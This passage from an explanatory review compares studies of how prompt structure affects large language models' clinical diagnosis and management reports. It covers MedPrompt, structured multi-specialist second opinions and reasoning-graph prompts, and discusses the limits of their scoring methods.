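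More elaborate prompts can improve a model's answers at one stage of a case and worsen them at another. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested MedPrompt on 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual. This method gives the model solved examples with written reasoning, asks the question several times with the options in a different order, and combines the answers. GPT-4o's score for choosing diagnostic tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for the differential diagnosis fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved at choosing tests, by 17.9 and 13.5 points.

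Those scores measure how many of the correct options a model selected and ignore any wrong ones it added. A model that orders more tests will therefore score higher, even if its judgement hasn't improved. Chai and Zomorrodi used about 30% of the cases as examples, which left roughly 25 for testing, and few of the differences were statistically significant. They suggest that long prompts distract a model from the details of the patient, but their experiment can't confirm this. They switched off Gemini's thinking mode, so the results don't apply to reasoning models.

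### Hospital cases and the models of 2026

In a more recent study, Bokov and colleagues used 300 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with their final diagnoses. Eight models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote second opinions in the roles of different specialists and then combined them into a final report. Each model did this once in free form and once with a prescribed structure for the clinical reasoning. Physicians rated reports on 110 of the cases, and the researchers used these ratings to calibrate a model that judged the reports on the other 190.

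The structured reports scored higher on average for seven of the eight models. The advantage was clearest in the plans for managing the patient, which averaged 2.740 with the structure and 2.436 without it. The choice of model affected quality more than the format did, and GPT-5.6-Sol scored highest on every component.

Bokov and colleagues' comparison of formats is fairer than the one between CARENLI and a single ordinary answer, because both versions went through the same stages of individual opinions and joint revision. As they point out, asking a model several times and combining the results can improve accuracy even without special rules, so a four-stage method has an advantage over one direct question. They cite a large test of medical systems built from several cooperating model roles, in which accuracy improved only moderately while the systems used more than ten times as much text.

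The result does not show what the structure improved. A format that includes a management plan makes a model less likely to leave something out, which is useful in itself. A judge may also give a higher score to a report whose sections match the scoring criteria. Neither effect would show that a model had become better at drawing the right conclusion from facts it already had.

*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) addresses this question more directly. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed 50 cases from the same journal under three prompts. The first asked only for a differential diagnosis with probabilities. The second told the model to argue against its leading diagnosis before giving a revised answer. The third required the model to summarize the problem, test each diagnosis against the evidence, and explicitly defend or change its decision. Every answer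 came from a single prompt, so the structured versions had no extra rounds of questioning. The paper describes the models' diagnostic reasoning as competent but inconsistent, which is a reason to run each prompt more than once on a case before concluding that it produces a better answer.

So reasoning models of 2026 still seem to write somewhat better reports with a structured prompt. The evidence is thinner and less encouraging for the errors that concern patients most. In the larger version of the inference benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored below 1% on prescriptions like the metformin one, with or without CARENLI's rules. Simply telling models to consider the specific mutation had almost no effect on their cancer drug recommendations, even for models as recent as Claude Opus 5.
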